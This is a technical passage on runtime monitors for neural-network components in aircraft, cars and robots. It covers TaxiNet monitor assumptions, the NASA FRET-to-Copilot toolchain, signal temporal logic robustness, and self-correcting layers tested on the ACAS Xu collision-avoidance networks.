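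For TaxiNet, *P* consists of Boeing's two requirements, the limits of 8 metres and 35 degrees. In the simplest version of the model, the taxiway has three bands, with boundaries 2.7 metres either side of the centre line. The heading also has three bands: left, straight (within about 11.7 degrees of the line) and right. The controller turns each pair of estimates into one of three commands. The model then gives these safe commands for the centre and right of the taxiway, and the left is the mirror image:

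| True position | True heading | Safe commands |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | Straight | Any |
| Centre | Pointing right | Turn left, go straight |
| Right | Straight | Turn left, go straight |
| Right | Pointing right | Turn left |

In the last row the aircraft is already near the right edge and heading towards it. Three different outputs make the controller turn left, so the rule for the network is:

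If the true position is 2.7 to 8 metres right and the true heading is 11.7 to 35 degrees right, the network must output one of

- centre, pointing right
- right, straight
- right, pointing right

Only the last of these is correct. The other two have either the wrong position or the wrong heading, but the rule allows them because the aircraft still turns left.

The difference is large in practice. Păsăreanu and colleagues measured how often the network put the test images in each of these bands. When the aircraft was in the right-hand band, the position output was correct 60.2% of the time and otherwise said centre. When the aircraft pointed right, the heading output was correct 51.6% of the time, said straight 37.7% of the time and left 10.7%. If the two errors are independent, as their model assumes, the network gets both values right in only 31% of cases in this state (0.602 × 0.516). But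 it satisfies the rule in 74%:

0.398 × 0.516 + 0.602 × 0.377 + 0.602 × 0.516 = 0.74

In the remaining 26% the model predicts that the next command would break one of Boeing's requirements.

The rule is only as reliable as its model of the controller. Suppose an aircraft is 3 metres right of the line and pointing 12 degrees right. The rule rejects a nearly perfect output of 2.5 metres right and 11 degrees right, because both numbers fall just inside the bands for "centre" and "straight" and the modelled controller would go straight on. It accepts a far worse output of 2.5 metres left and 34 degrees right. With the proportional steering law used in another simulation of the task, the nearly perfect output would have given −0.74 × 2.5 − 0.44 × 11 = −6.7 degrees, a turn back towards the line. Engineers therefore have to derive the rule again whenever they change the controller.

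The model also leaves out situations that a real aircraft could easily be in. The modelled aircraft ends a step pointing left only if it has just moved one band to the left, so it is never in the right-hand band and pointing left. The method places no restriction on states that the model cannot reach, so it would accept any output in that situation.

### The rule needs the true position

The derived rule is conditional on the true position, which the supervisor does not have. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest getting the position from other sensors where possible.

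An independent sensor can be useful here even if it is too coarse or too intermittent to steer by. It only has to place the aircraft in a band more than 5 metres wide. Because the sensor will have some error, the supervisor can safely accept an output only if the rules for every state consistent with the reading permit it. The following constructed cases use the safe commands derived above.

| Independent reading, with its largest possible error | Possible true states | Commands the supervisor can allow |
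|---|---|---|
| 2 m right ± 0.5 m, 15° right ± 2° | Centre, pointing right | Turn left, go straight |
| 2 m right ± 1 m, 15° right ± 2° | Centre or right, pointing right | Turn left |
| 2 m right ± 1 m, 0° ± 15° | Centre or right, any heading | None |

In the second case the aircraft may already be past the 2.7-metre boundary, so the supervisor has to apply the stricter rule. If the position error can be as large as *e* metres, the stricter rule must start at a reading of 2.7 − *e*, which is 1.7 metres for an error of 1 metre. An aircraft that is really 2 metres to the right could safely go straight for the moment, but the supervisor would raise a false alarm and reject the output.

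In the third case, no output is in both permitted sets. If the aircraft is in the centre and pointing left, a left turn is unsafe, but if it is on the right and pointing right, only a left turn is safe. No network output is acceptable, so the supervisor has to use its fallback. The calculation also assumes that the sensor error never exceeds the stated maximum. If a GPS receiver is usually within a metre but occasionally out by five, the guarantee fails on those occasions.

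Păsăreanu and colleagues also derive a monitor that needs no second sensor. It assumes the aircraft starts in the centre, pointing straight ahead, and calculates its position and heading from the commands the network's estimates have produced since then. For example, if the estimates have just caused a right turn, the model places the aircraft on the right, facing right, and the monitor accepts only outputs that lead to a left turn. When they added this monitor to the model, a model checker confirmed that the aircraft never broke either requirement.

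This is dead reckoning, so a gust of wind or a slippery surface could move a real aircraft away from its calculated position, and no measurement would correct the error. The monitor also aborts eventually, because the probability that the network breaks the assumption approaches 1 as taxi runs get longer. That probability rises much more slowly for a more accurate network.

The method formally tests whether a requirement can be checked with a given set of signals. Removing signals from the monitor either makes the assumption more restrictive or leaves it unchanged. If no rule over the remaining signals can guarantee safety, the method returns an empty assumption, and the engineers know they need another sensor.

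Running the monitor should take little computation. The version without a second sensor has 7 states, compared with 99 in the model of the controller and aircraft. With 101 position bands instead of three, it has 301 states, and generating it took 82 seconds on a laptop.

### What engineers report

Few teams start with a complete model of their controller and vehicle. For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, Hans-Martin Heyn and colleagues in Gothenburg interviewed ten practitioners who work on learned components for critical systems, mostly in the car industry. Two were academics with industry experience. The researchers identified 17 challenges in six groups.

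| Group | Challenges | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of explanation for the network's decisions | 3 | No access to the model's inner states |
| Missing conditions for runtime checks | 2 | Unclear metrics |
| Missing guidelines for selecting data | 4 | No measure of variety |
| Overhead of monitoring | 3 | Limited computing power |
| Unclear design domain | 2 | Uncertainty about the context of use |
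| Unsuitable safety standards | 3 | No guidance on probabilistic faults in software |

Five interviewees had trouble defining metrics for a runtime check. Many networks attach a confidence score to each output, which makes it an obvious candidate, but the interviewees did not know how the score relates to correct behaviour. One of them, a functional safety manager, called confidence really important and then asked, "But what can actually go wrong here?" The study recommends relating confidence to clearly defined performance metrics before using it in a monitor. For example, a team would have to measure how often outputs with a score of 0.9 are correct, and whether that rate holds at night or in rain.

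Four interviewees said they could see only the model's inputs and outputs. One, a developer of automatic driving functions, explained that the supplier did not want to disclose the details. Without access to the model's internals, monitors cannot read its activations. Failures are also hard to diagnose, and the developer could not tell whether a fault lay in classification, planning or execution.

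The study advises companies to avoid restrictive protection of intellectual property, but suppliers have little reason to follow this advice. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026) takes the more practical approach of treating performance indicators as part of the interface that the companies must specify. A supplier could then deliver a quality measure with each output and keep the model closed, though the carmaker would still need evidence that the measure is reliable.

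Computing power is scarce in a car, and the same developer thought that the monitor might need a separate device. The monitor also has to be fast. Another interviewee told Malleswaran and Dinakaran that the system might have to trigger the brakes within 20 milliseconds if a large obstacle suddenly appears, and detecting the fault takes up part of that time. A principal engineer said that requiring a "second opinion" on each detection lowers the true positive rate, so the system acts on fewer real objects. Malleswaran and Dinakaran suggest dividing the safety requirements between the model and the monitor, which might allow a lighter monitor.

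Ten interviews can show that these problems exist, but not how common they are. *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 91 practitioners from various industries. About a third answered the question about challenges. Of their responses, 40% concerned operational overhead, 31% concerned setup and configuration, including the choice of metrics and alert thresholds, and only 8% concerned data quality and availability, which includes missing ground truth.

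That low figure is probably weak evidence about cars or aircraft, because most respondents did not work on safety-critical machines. Many businesses can wait to find out whether a prediction was right, for example until a customer repays a loan or defaults, but a supervisor that has to brake within milliseconds cannot. In the same survey, 44% said that finding and fixing a runtime problem took them one to two days.

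Five interviewees said that the standards they used gave no suitable guidance for developing learned models. Since then, car manufacturers have gained ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), it adds a step in which engineers allocate safety requirements to the AI system. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that the new standard assumes engineers have already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates and other targets for the AI component. It says engineers have not done this for cars that drive themselves but can ask the driver to take over. The York researchers found the same gap in AMLAS and SACE.

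Missing ground truth is also an open problem. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*. Fifteen reported missing ground truth as a challenge and eight offered ways to address it, such as proxy metrics, but it is still unclear how far those proxies can be trusted. Of the 78 sources that presented a monitoring approach or tool, 45 gave no formal evaluation, 24 tested it offline or under controlled conditions, and nine evaluated it in live use.

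## Turning a written requirement into a monitoring program

Once engineers have a rule that the supervisor can check, they need a program to check it on every cycle. Writing this program by hand is risky because a phrase such as "within 10 seconds" leaves several decisions to the programmer, and a faulty monitor can abort a mission or miss a hazard. NASA researchers have built a chain of three open-source tools that generates the monitor from the requirement. FRET, the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, translates restricted English into a logical formula. Ogma translates the formula into Copilot, a language for writing monitors, and the Copilot compiler produces C code.

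*Monitoring ROS2* (Perez, Mavridou and colleagues, 2022) takes one requirement from its written form to a monitoring program. The requirement is for a four-rotor air taxi whose motors draw more current in strong wind, which can drain the battery before the aircraft reaches its destination. If a motor's current stays above a set threshold for 10 seconds while the wind speed is above its own threshold, the current must fall to the current threshold or below within 10 seconds.

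### From restricted English to a formula

FRET requirements are written in a restricted English called FRETISH and have up to six fields. The table shows these fields for the motor, with invented thresholds of 20 amperes and 12 metres per second.

| Field | What it specifies | Motor requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The mode in which the requirement applies | Omitted, so it always applies |
| Condition | What triggers the requirement | persisted(10, current > 20 & wind > 12) |
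| Component | The part of the system concerned | The motor |
| Shall | A fixed keyword | shall |
| Timing | When the response is due | within 10 seconds |
| Response | What must then be true | satisfy current <= 20 |

The expression persisted(10, …) becomes true when its contents have held for the previous ten time steps and also hold now. At one step per second, that takes 11 readings spanning 10 seconds.

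FRET translates the requirement into past-time metric temporal logic, a temporal logic with numerical time limits whose formulas refer only to the present and the past. Three of its operators are enough here:

- Y *a*: *a* held at the previous step.
- O[*m*,*n*] *a*: *a* held at least once between *m* and *n* steps ago.
- H *a*: *a* has held at every step so far. H[*m*,*n*] limits this to the steps between *m* and *n* steps ago.

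Let *high* mean that current and wind are both above their thresholds, and *low* that the current is at or below 20 amperes. The condition is then

*sustained* = O[10,10] *high* ∧ H[0,10] *high*

The first half makes sure that ten earlier steps exist. Without it, a single high reading at start-up would count as sustained. Conrad, Titolo and colleagues (2022), in *A Compositional Proof Framework for FRETish Requirements*, set out FRET's translation rules. Applied to this requirement and simplified, they give

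H( O[10,10](*sustained* ∧ Y ¬*sustained*) → O[0,9] *low* )

The formula means that, at every step so far, if the condition became true exactly ten steps earlier, the current was low at least once in the ten steps since.

FRET's own output is much longer. In *Automated Translation of Natural Language Requirements to Runtime Monitors*, Perez, Mavridou and colleagues give the formula for a similar rule, which requires an aircraft flying below 100 metres per second to regain that speed within 10 seconds. The rule applies only in flight mode, so the formula also has to handle the start and end of each flight, and it repeats one core clause four times, which makes it hard to write correctly by hand.

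### From the formula to C

The engineers next tell FRET the data type of each variable and whether it is an input, an output or an expression built from others. Ogma then converts the formula piece by piece into a Copilot stream, which is a value that Copilot recomputes at every step. Ogma also attaches a handler, a function to call when the formula is false.

To connect the compiled C code to the rest of the system, the application writes the latest sensor readings into global variables, calls a function named step(), and supplies the handler. The code has no loops, recursion or dynamic memory allocation, so it runs in predictable time and memory, which matters for a supervisor that has only milliseconds to react.

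The tools leave the body of the handler for engineers to write. *From Requirements to Autonomous Flight* (Dutle, Titolo and colleagues, 2020), which applies the chain to NASA's software for autonomous drones, notes that runtime verification detects violations but cannot enforce correct operation. In that paper's design, a violation alerts the operator. The monitor becomes a safety supervisor only if the handler intervenes.

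### When the violation can first be reported

The constructed trace below has one reading per second.

| Time (s) | Current (A) | Wind (m/s) | *sustained* | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 15 | 8 | False | True |
| 3–12 | 24 | 14 | False | True |
| 13 | 24 | 14 | True for the first time | True |
| 14–22 | 24 | 14 | True | True |
| 23 | 24 | 14 | True | False |
| 24 | 18 | 14 | False | False |

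The current first exceeds its threshold at 3 seconds, and the monitor reports a violation 20 seconds later, at 23 seconds. The current must stay high for 10 seconds before the condition counts as sustained, and the requirement then allows another 10 seconds for the response. A faster computer would not shorten the delay, because at 22 seconds the current could still fall at 23 and meet the requirement. If the battery cannot tolerate 20 seconds of high current, the engineers have to change the requirement.

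In the last row, the current is back to normal, but the formula stays false because the outer H covers the whole history. Perez and colleagues saw the same behavior when they ran their airspeed monitor in the flight simulator X-Plane. They stalled the aircraft, and the monitor triggered after 10 seconds below the speed limit and stayed triggered after the aircraft had recovered. This behavior suits a flight log, but a supervisor that hands control back to the network after a recovery needs to restart the monitor or drop the outer H.

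### A requirement on a network's output

The York team's lane-keeping system must have fewer than 94 consecutive frames without a detection. In FRETISH this becomes:

upon !lane_detected LaneDetector shall within 93 ticks satisfy lane_detected

A tick is one time step, here one camera frame, and the exclamation mark means "not". The first missed frame triggers the requirement, and a detection must follow by the 94th frame. If *first* is true only at the first step of the run, the formula is

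H( O[93,93](¬*detected* ∧ (Y *detected* ∨ *first*)) → O[0,92] *detected* )

The monitor reports a violation on the 94th missed frame. At 100 frames per second this is 0.93 seconds after the first miss, and the car has travelled 29 metres.

FRET also accepts requirements that no monitor can check. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) describes work with the aerospace company RTX on an aircraft perception system that includes neural networks. One RTX requirement is that in ideal conditions the system's estimate shall equal the true value. FRET produced a formula for it, which RTX could analyse against a mathematical model of the system because the model provides the true value, but that value isn't available in flight. Another requirement is that the system shall detect an intrusion on the runway with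 a probability above 0.99. Checking this also requires ground truth, and no single flight can show whether a probability was met.

### Why monitors look backwards

A past-time formula is either true or false at every step, because everything it refers to has already happened. A future-time version of the motor rule would be "whenever the condition becomes true, the current will be low within 10 seconds", which is undecided until the current falls or the 10 seconds pass. FRET generates both versions, and Conrad and colleagues note that runtime monitors usually use past-time formulas.

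Future-time formulas can still be monitored. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) uses progression, which rewrites the formula after each observation into whatever remains to be satisfied. Four seconds after the trigger, the motor rule would have become "the current must be low within 6 seconds". Progression doesn't produce a verdict any sooner, but an engineer can read the remaining formula to see what is still required.

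If engineers leave out the timing field, FRET assumes "eventually". No finite run can prove that something will never happen, so FRET's past-time formula treats the present moment as the end of the run. Under Conrad and colleagues' rules, a monitor for an "eventually" requirement that always applies is therefore false from the trigger until the response arrives, and it raises an alarm before the system has had time to respond. "Eventually" was among the most common timings in the four projects that Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2025) describe in *Adventures in FRET and Specification*. Requirements written for design-time analysis may need explicit deadlines before anyone generates monitors from them.

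Some useful rules do not fit this logic. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking systems, gives the example of a limit on the false-alarm rate over a rolling window. The logic uses only true and false values and has no natural way to compute a rate, so such a rule needs a language that can count. FRET also has no direct way to write "for every pedestrian", and Farrell and colleagues had to add auxiliary variables to express seven such requirements for an inspection robot.

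### Measuring the distance to a violation

Signal temporal logic applies to quantities that vary continuously, such as speed or distance. It gives a number, called the robustness, as well as a yes or no. The number is positive when the rule holds and negative when it does not, and its size shows by how much. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, use this logic to monitor a pedestrian detector. One of their example rules is:

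Whenever an object classified as a pedestrian is less than 30 metres away, the network's confidence must exceed 0.8 within 0.1 seconds.

The robustness of "confidence exceeds 0.8" is the confidence minus 0.8. For "within 0.1 seconds", the monitor takes the largest value in that period, since one good frame is enough. Suppose a pedestrian is 12 metres away and the confidence in three successive frames is 0.62, 0.71 and 0.77. Then

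max(0.62 − 0.8, 0.71 − 0.8, 0.77 − 0.8) = max(−0.18, −0.09, −0.03) = −0.03

The network has broken the rule by 0.03. If the last confidence had been 0.85, the robustness would have been +0.05, and a supervisor could treat such a small margin as a warning.

When a rule mixes different quantities, its robustness values can be in different units. For "if A then B", the robustness is the larger of B's value and the negative of A's. At 12 metres, A ("less than 30 metres away") has a value of 18, so the robustness is max(−18, −0.03) = −0.03, as before. At 29.99 metres, A's value is only 0.01, so the robustness is max(−0.01, −0.03) = −0.01. The second result is a distance in metres and the first is a difference in confidence, so engineers have to put them on a common scale before comparing them.

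### When the requirement is wrong

A monitor can implement its requirement correctly and still miss the hazard. Suppose the air taxi's current stays at 24 amperes for ten readings, drops to 20 for one, and repeats this pattern for the whole flight. The rule never fires because its condition requires 11 high readings in a row, but the current averages 23.6 amperes and the battery drains.

Yang and Wang's experiment shows the same problem in a perception system. They ran a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator with a rule that the detector's confidence must exceed 0.8 in at least 90% of frames while a pedestrian is within 30 metres ahead. In 100 ordinary scenarios the monitor raised no false alarms, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%. In 100 difficult scenarios, with rain, glare, fog and obstructions, the detector failed 31 times and the monitor caught 29 of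 the failures. This high detection rate is unsurprising because they identified failures by logging breaches of the same rule.

In both misses, the network confidently classified the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, so a rule about objects classified as pedestrians did not apply. Yang and Wang propose a rule that an actual pedestrian must never be classified as a statue. But that rule refers to ground truth, so it can be used to test the network but not to supervise it at runtime.

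Tools such as FRET can help people notice a bad requirement. According to a NASA tutorial, FRET explains each requirement in words, diagrams and an interactive simulation, and checks whether the requirements are consistent. Much of the benefit seems to come from the conversations this starts. For an aircraft engine controller, Collins Aerospace supplied 14 requirements in English and 20 test cases, which Farrell and colleagues expanded into 42 FRETISH requirements. *FRETting about Requirements* (2021) reports that the company's engineers reviewed the FRETISH versions and cleared up ambiguities. RTX and the FRET team spent about 30 hours over several months on 21 requirements. The published English version of one still requires detection "with probability greater than 0.99%", while the FRETISH version has 0.9999. A detector that missed 99 intrusions in 100 would satisfy the English version.

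The 10-second and 20-ampere limits have to come from the hazard analysis, because no tool in the chain can determine whether they are right.

### When the formula does not mean what the engineers meant

Translating the English requirement into a formula can also introduce errors, some of them harmful. In a harmless example from the drone project, the English requirement is to stay at least 250 feet from another aircraft horizontally or 50 feet vertically. The FRETISH version requires a horizontal distance greater than 250 feet or a vertical distance greater than 50, so an aircraft exactly 250 feet away at the same height satisfies the English requirement but violates the FRETISH version.

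FRETISH distinguishes "upon", which triggers a requirement when its condition becomes true, from "whenever", which triggers it at every step at which the condition is true. If an engineer writes Yang and Wang's pedestrian rule with "upon", the network has to be confident only once, in the first tenth of a second after the pedestrian comes within 30 metres. Its confidence could then collapse without breaking the rule. The FRET team added "whenever" only recently. RTX's engineers said that FRET makes formalisation accessible to typical engineers, but that understanding conditions and modes requires more than a novice's intuition.

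Once the FRETISH requirement is right, tools can remove most of the remaining risk. Conrad and colleagues used PVS, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that FRET's past-time formulas match the defined meaning of FRETISH for all 160 combinations of scope, condition and timing that FRET then offered. The proof exposed two oversights in the published description of the algorithm, though the software handled both correctly. In one, the description left out the case where a mode is already active at the start.

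Mavridou and colleagues found mistakes in their own formulas when they extended FRET to probabilities. Their automated tests generated more than 7,000 small models and compared each formula's result with the expected answer. One mistake was using an operator that imposes no constraint if a mode never ends, instead of one that always applies. They write that the incorrect and correct formulas look so similar that a manual inspection could easily miss the difference.

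Requirements also change, and repeated definitions make it easy to update one copy and forget another. In the engine controller's requirements, "sensor faults" appeared in four parent requirements, and eight more repeated its definition. Luckcuck, Farrell and Sheridan (2022), in *Why just FRET when you can Refactor?*, moved such definitions into separate requirements, then checked that the meaning had not changed by using a tool that compares temporal logic formulas.

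### When the code does not implement the formula

The last translation, from formula to running code, is the easiest to check mechanically. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes CopilotVerifier, which proves that the generated C is equivalent to the Copilot specification by matching their behaviour step by step. The PVS proof covers the stage from FRETISH to formula, but neither proof covers Ogma's translation from formula to Copilot.

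Perez and colleagues tested the complete chain on two sets of requirements from Lockheed Martin. They attached the generated monitors to the control software and fed it random inputs. The violations they found agreed with earlier results from model checking, and the tests returned results within seconds in cases where the model checkers had timed out.

Engineers still have to connect the monitors to the rest of the system. FRETISH counts time in steps, so ten steps last 10 seconds only if the application calls step() once a second. The prototype for ROS2, a widely used software framework for robots, re-ran every monitor whenever any input arrived. If current and wind readings each arrived ten times a second, ten steps would pass in half a second. Running the monitors on a fixed clock was future work. The prototype also sent an empty message only when it detected a violation, so a crashed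 monitor would look the same as a system that was obeying its requirements.

Another way to close the gap between formula and code is to prove properties of the running program itself. *LeanSafeHRC* (Rashid, 2026) does this for a monitor that supervises a robot working beside people. Rashid wrote the monitor in Lean 4, which is both a programming language and a proof checker. The monitor uses the distance to the person, the robot's speed, the contact force and an emergency signal to classify each situation as safe, warning, danger or emergency. It then lets the robot continue, slows it, or orders a protective or emergency stop.

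Lean has checked proofs of three main properties:

- The monitor only chooses actions that the policy allows for the assessed risk.
- It lets the robot continue at full speed only when the assessed risk is "safe".
- It always chooses the least restrictive action that the policy allows.

The last of these is a form of permissiveness. All three are defined relative to the thresholds and hold for any values the user sets. If someone set the stopping distance to one centimetre, the proofs would still be valid, but the robot would be dangerous. The monitor also checks each moment separately, so it cannot express a rule such as the motor requirement. Rashid ran it on seven constructed situations and has not yet connected it to a robot or live sensors.

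### Rules drafted by language models

Writing FRETISH takes training, and several recent papers propose having language models write the first draft. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025) suggests using them to turn informal requirements into candidate specifications and monitors for autonomous systems. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* lists what would still need to be checked for each draft: that its syntax is correct, its types are consistent, some behaviour can satisfy it, it can be traced to the original requirement, and it agrees with the system's observed behaviour. Both papers are research agendas, and neither tests a drafted monitor on a machine.

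Some experimental evidence exists, mostly from other settings. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) reports that language models can generate temporal rules from written policies for software agents. With its enforcement system, agents obeyed their rules with 100% conformance on several benchmarks, but that figure doesn't measure whether the drafted rules captured the policy.

Mavridou and colleagues report that in one of their projects, translating English into temporal logic through FRETISH was significantly more accurate than translating it directly, but they give no figures. They cite another study in which intermediate steps raised correctness by 18 to 43%, but it concerned translating program code, so the gain for requirements could be quite different. Training data is another obstacle. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*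 (2026) describes an earlier system trained on synthetic examples because real requirements paired with formulas are scarce.

Drafting in FRETISH also lets engineers concentrate on whether the sentence is right, because the proven translation handles the formula. Automatic checks will not settle that question. If a model drafted the pedestrian rule with "upon" instead of "whenever", the sentence would still have valid syntax, correct types and a clear link to the original requirement, and a detector could easily satisfy it. To expose the mistake, someone has to run the rule on a trace in which the network recognises a pedestrian and then loses confidence, and know that the monitor should report a violation.

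## Checking and correcting the network's outputs

Some requirements, like the earlier rule for the insulin pump, have the form "if an input satisfies P, its output must satisfy Q." A supervisor can check such a rule without ground truth, and it can sometimes correct a bad output instead of rejecting it.

### The collision-avoidance networks

The standard test case for these rules is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. When another aircraft comes near, the system issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, or a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second. The original design looks up each advisory's score in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is too large for many aircraft computers. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision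 Avoidance Systems*, trained neural networks to approximate the table and found that they performed as well as the table in simulation. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Together they take up less than 3 megabytes.

Each network receives five numbers: the distance ρ to the intruder, the intruder's direction θ relative to the aircraft's own heading, the intruder's heading ψ relative to that heading, and the two speeds. Its output is a score for each advisory. Since the inputs are physical quantities and not pixels, engineers can write rules about them directly. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, set out ten. One covers an intruder that is directly ahead and closing:

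If
- 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800 feet,
- −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06 radians (within 3.4 degrees of dead ahead),
- ψ ≥ 3.10 radians (within 2.4 degrees of head-on),
- the aircraft's own speed is at least 980 feet per second, and
- the intruder's speed is at least 960 feet per second,

then "clear of conflict" must not be the top advisory.

Reluplex is a verifier, a program that either proves that no input in the stated region breaks a rule or finds an input that does. It proved the head-on rule for all 42 networks to which the rule applies. Another rule requires that "clear of conflict" never rank last when an intruder is more than 55,947 feet away and far slower than the aircraft. This rule failed on 35 networks. Katz and colleagues report that the failure was later found acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory.

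One counterexample is enough to refute a rule, so a verifier's verdict doesn't show how often a supervisor would have to step in. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, estimated the share of the input region that breaks the distant-intruder rule. For five of the networks, their bounds lie between about 0.5% and 5%, with 99% confidence. These percentages count all possible inputs in the region equally, but real encounters may be distributed quite differently.

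### The self-correcting layer

Leino, Fromherz and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification*, add a final layer to the network that enforces rules about the order of the scores. Nine of the ten ACAS Xu rules are of this type. The tenth limits the size of a score, which the layer cannot handle. In the original networks the lowest score marks the best advisory, but Leino and colleagues reverse this, so that the highest score wins. The layer works as follows:

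1. It tests the precondition P of every rule against the input. The rules whose preconditions hold are active.
2. If the network's output already satisfies every active rule, the layer passes it on unchanged.
3. Otherwise, the layer combines the active postconditions and expands them into a list of alternatives. Each alternative is a set of demands of the form "advisory A must score higher than advisory B".
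4. It moves to the front those alternatives that let the network's top choice stay on top.
5. For each alternative in turn, it draws a graph with one node per advisory and an arrow from A to B wherever A must score higher than B. If the arrows form a cycle, an advisory would have to score higher than itself, so no ranking can work. The layer takes the first alternative without a cycle.
6. If every alternative contains a cycle, the rules conflict and the layer abstains.
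7. It ranks the advisories so that every arrow points down the ranking, and puts the network's top choice first if no arrow points to it. Then it hands out the network's own scores in that order, highest first.

In the paper's worked example, the distant-intruder rule is active and the network returns the scores [100, 900, 300, 140, 500]. "Clear of conflict" has the lowest score, which the rule forbids. The rule offers four alternatives, since "clear of conflict" may outrank any one of the four turns. Suppose the layer takes the alternative in which it outranks "weak right". The graph then has a single arrow and no cycle. No arrow points to "weak left", the network's top choice, so it stays first. One ranking that fits is weak left, strong right, clear of conflict, weak right, strong left. Handing out 900, 500, 300, 140 and 100 in that order gives the corrected output:

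| Advisory | Network's score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | 100 | 300 |
| Weak left | 900 | 900 |
| Weak right | 300 | 140 |
| Strong left | 140 | 100 |
| Strong right | 500 | 500 |

The output is now [300, 900, 140, 100, 500]. The layer could have made a smaller change by swapping the scores of "clear of conflict" and "strong left" so that "clear of conflict" outranked "strong left".

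The list of alternatives can become long. Two active rules with four alternatives each give 16 combinations, and ten such rules give more than a million. Leino and colleagues found that adding randomly generated rules hardly affected the running time, because the search usually ended early. But a supervisor with a deadline has to be designed for the worst case, so engineers should limit how many preconditions can hold at once.

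### What the theorems guarantee

Let Φ(*x*, *y*) mean that output *y* obeys every active rule for input *x*. Leino and colleagues prove two main results:

- Safety: for every input *x*, if any output *y* satisfies Φ(*x*, *y*), then the corrected output satisfies it too. The layer abstains only when no output could.
- Accuracy preservation: suppose that for every input, some output obeys the rules and has the correct advisory on top. Then wherever the original network's top advisory is correct, the corrected network's top advisory is correct as well.

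Both hold for any network, whatever its size or training, because the layer doesn't use the network's internals. They require that no two scores are equal and that a program can decide each precondition from the input. The accuracy theorem also requires the rules to be right. If a rule forbids the correct advisory, the layer still applies the rule, and the aircraft gets the wrong advice.

Engineers can look for conflicts between rules before release. Leino and colleagues give the example of one rule that applies when *x* ≤ 0.5 and an opposite rule that applies when *x* ≥ 0.5. They conflict at exactly 0.5, where the layer would abstain. Making one of the inequalities strict removes the conflict.

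The guarantee covers each output of the network, but not what the rest of the system does with it. ACAS Xu does not know the intruder's exact position, so it runs the network for several possible states, weights the scores by how likely each state is, and chooses the advisory with the highest total. The scores of lower-ranked advisories therefore affect the choice. In the following constructed case, the intruder is nearly dead ahead and is equally likely to be slightly to the right or slightly to the left. The case omits the weak turns, which score lower.

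| Possible state | Clear of conflict | Strong left | Strong right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder slightly to the right | 500 | 600 | 100 |
| Intruder slightly to the left | 500 | 100 | 600 |
| Average | 500 | 350 | 350 |

Both outputs satisfy the head-on rule because each ranks a turn first, but their average violates the rule and the aircraft flies straight on. A supervisor for such a system would also have to check the combined advisory.

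### What the experiments measured

Of the 45 networks, 36 broke at least one of their rules. Leino and colleagues compared their layer with ART, a training method that penalises the network for breaking rules. They also tested both methods on a network that predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide. Each of that network's 500 rules requires the same answer throughout a small region around one input.

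| | Original | ART | Self-correcting layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-compliant ACAS Xu networks made compliant | 0 of 36 | 36 of 36 | 36 of 36 |
| Accuracy of these networks | 100% | 94.4% | 100% |
| Vehicle-collision rules guaranteed | 328 of 500 | 481 of 500 | 500 of 500 |
| Accuracy of the vehicle-collision network | 99.9% | 96.8% | 99.9% |

The layer added 0.26 milliseconds per input on ACAS Xu, which made predictions up to eight times slower, but only because the networks are so small. It added 0.77 and 0.82 milliseconds on two image classifiers with about 1 million and 24 million parameters. These times come from a powerful desktop graphics processor, and an aircraft computer would probably be slower.

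The corrected networks' 100% accuracy on ACAS Xu shows only that the correction layer never changed the top advisory on a test input. The original training data is not public, so the test used 5,000 random inputs per network and took the original networks' outputs as the correct labels. The original networks therefore scored 100% by construction.

The layer had little chance of changing the top advisory. Katz and colleagues found that 35 of the 36 networks broke the distant-intruder rule, but correcting a violation of that rule never changes it. Reluplex had already proved that the networks obey most of the rules that could force a different advisory. The exceptions were a rule that failed on one network and a rule that the verifier ran out of time to check on one network. So the experiment shows that the layer enforces rules with little overhead, but it provides almost no evidence about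 the quality of the advice the layer substitutes.

### Why a compliant output can still be wrong

Many safety rules forbid an output without specifying a replacement. The head-on rule, for example, excludes one advisory and permits the other four. If the network selects "clear of conflict", the layer has to select a turn instead, but the rule doesn't determine whether left or right leads away from the intruder. The layer can get that information only from the network's remaining scores, and the network has just made a serious mistake on the same input.

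In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) examined whether the networks prevent collisions. They started from every state in which two aircraft are within 500 feet at the same altitude, and worked backwards one second at a time to see whether the networks' advisories could have led there. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate turns and an intruder that flies straight, all of which favour the system. The search still found collision courses, usually in less than a minute. In one of them, the intruder is approaching from behind and the aircraft is already moving out of its path when the network issues a turn advisory that takes the aircraft back into it. The head-on rule holds for nearly all of these networks, but it does not prevent such a collision.

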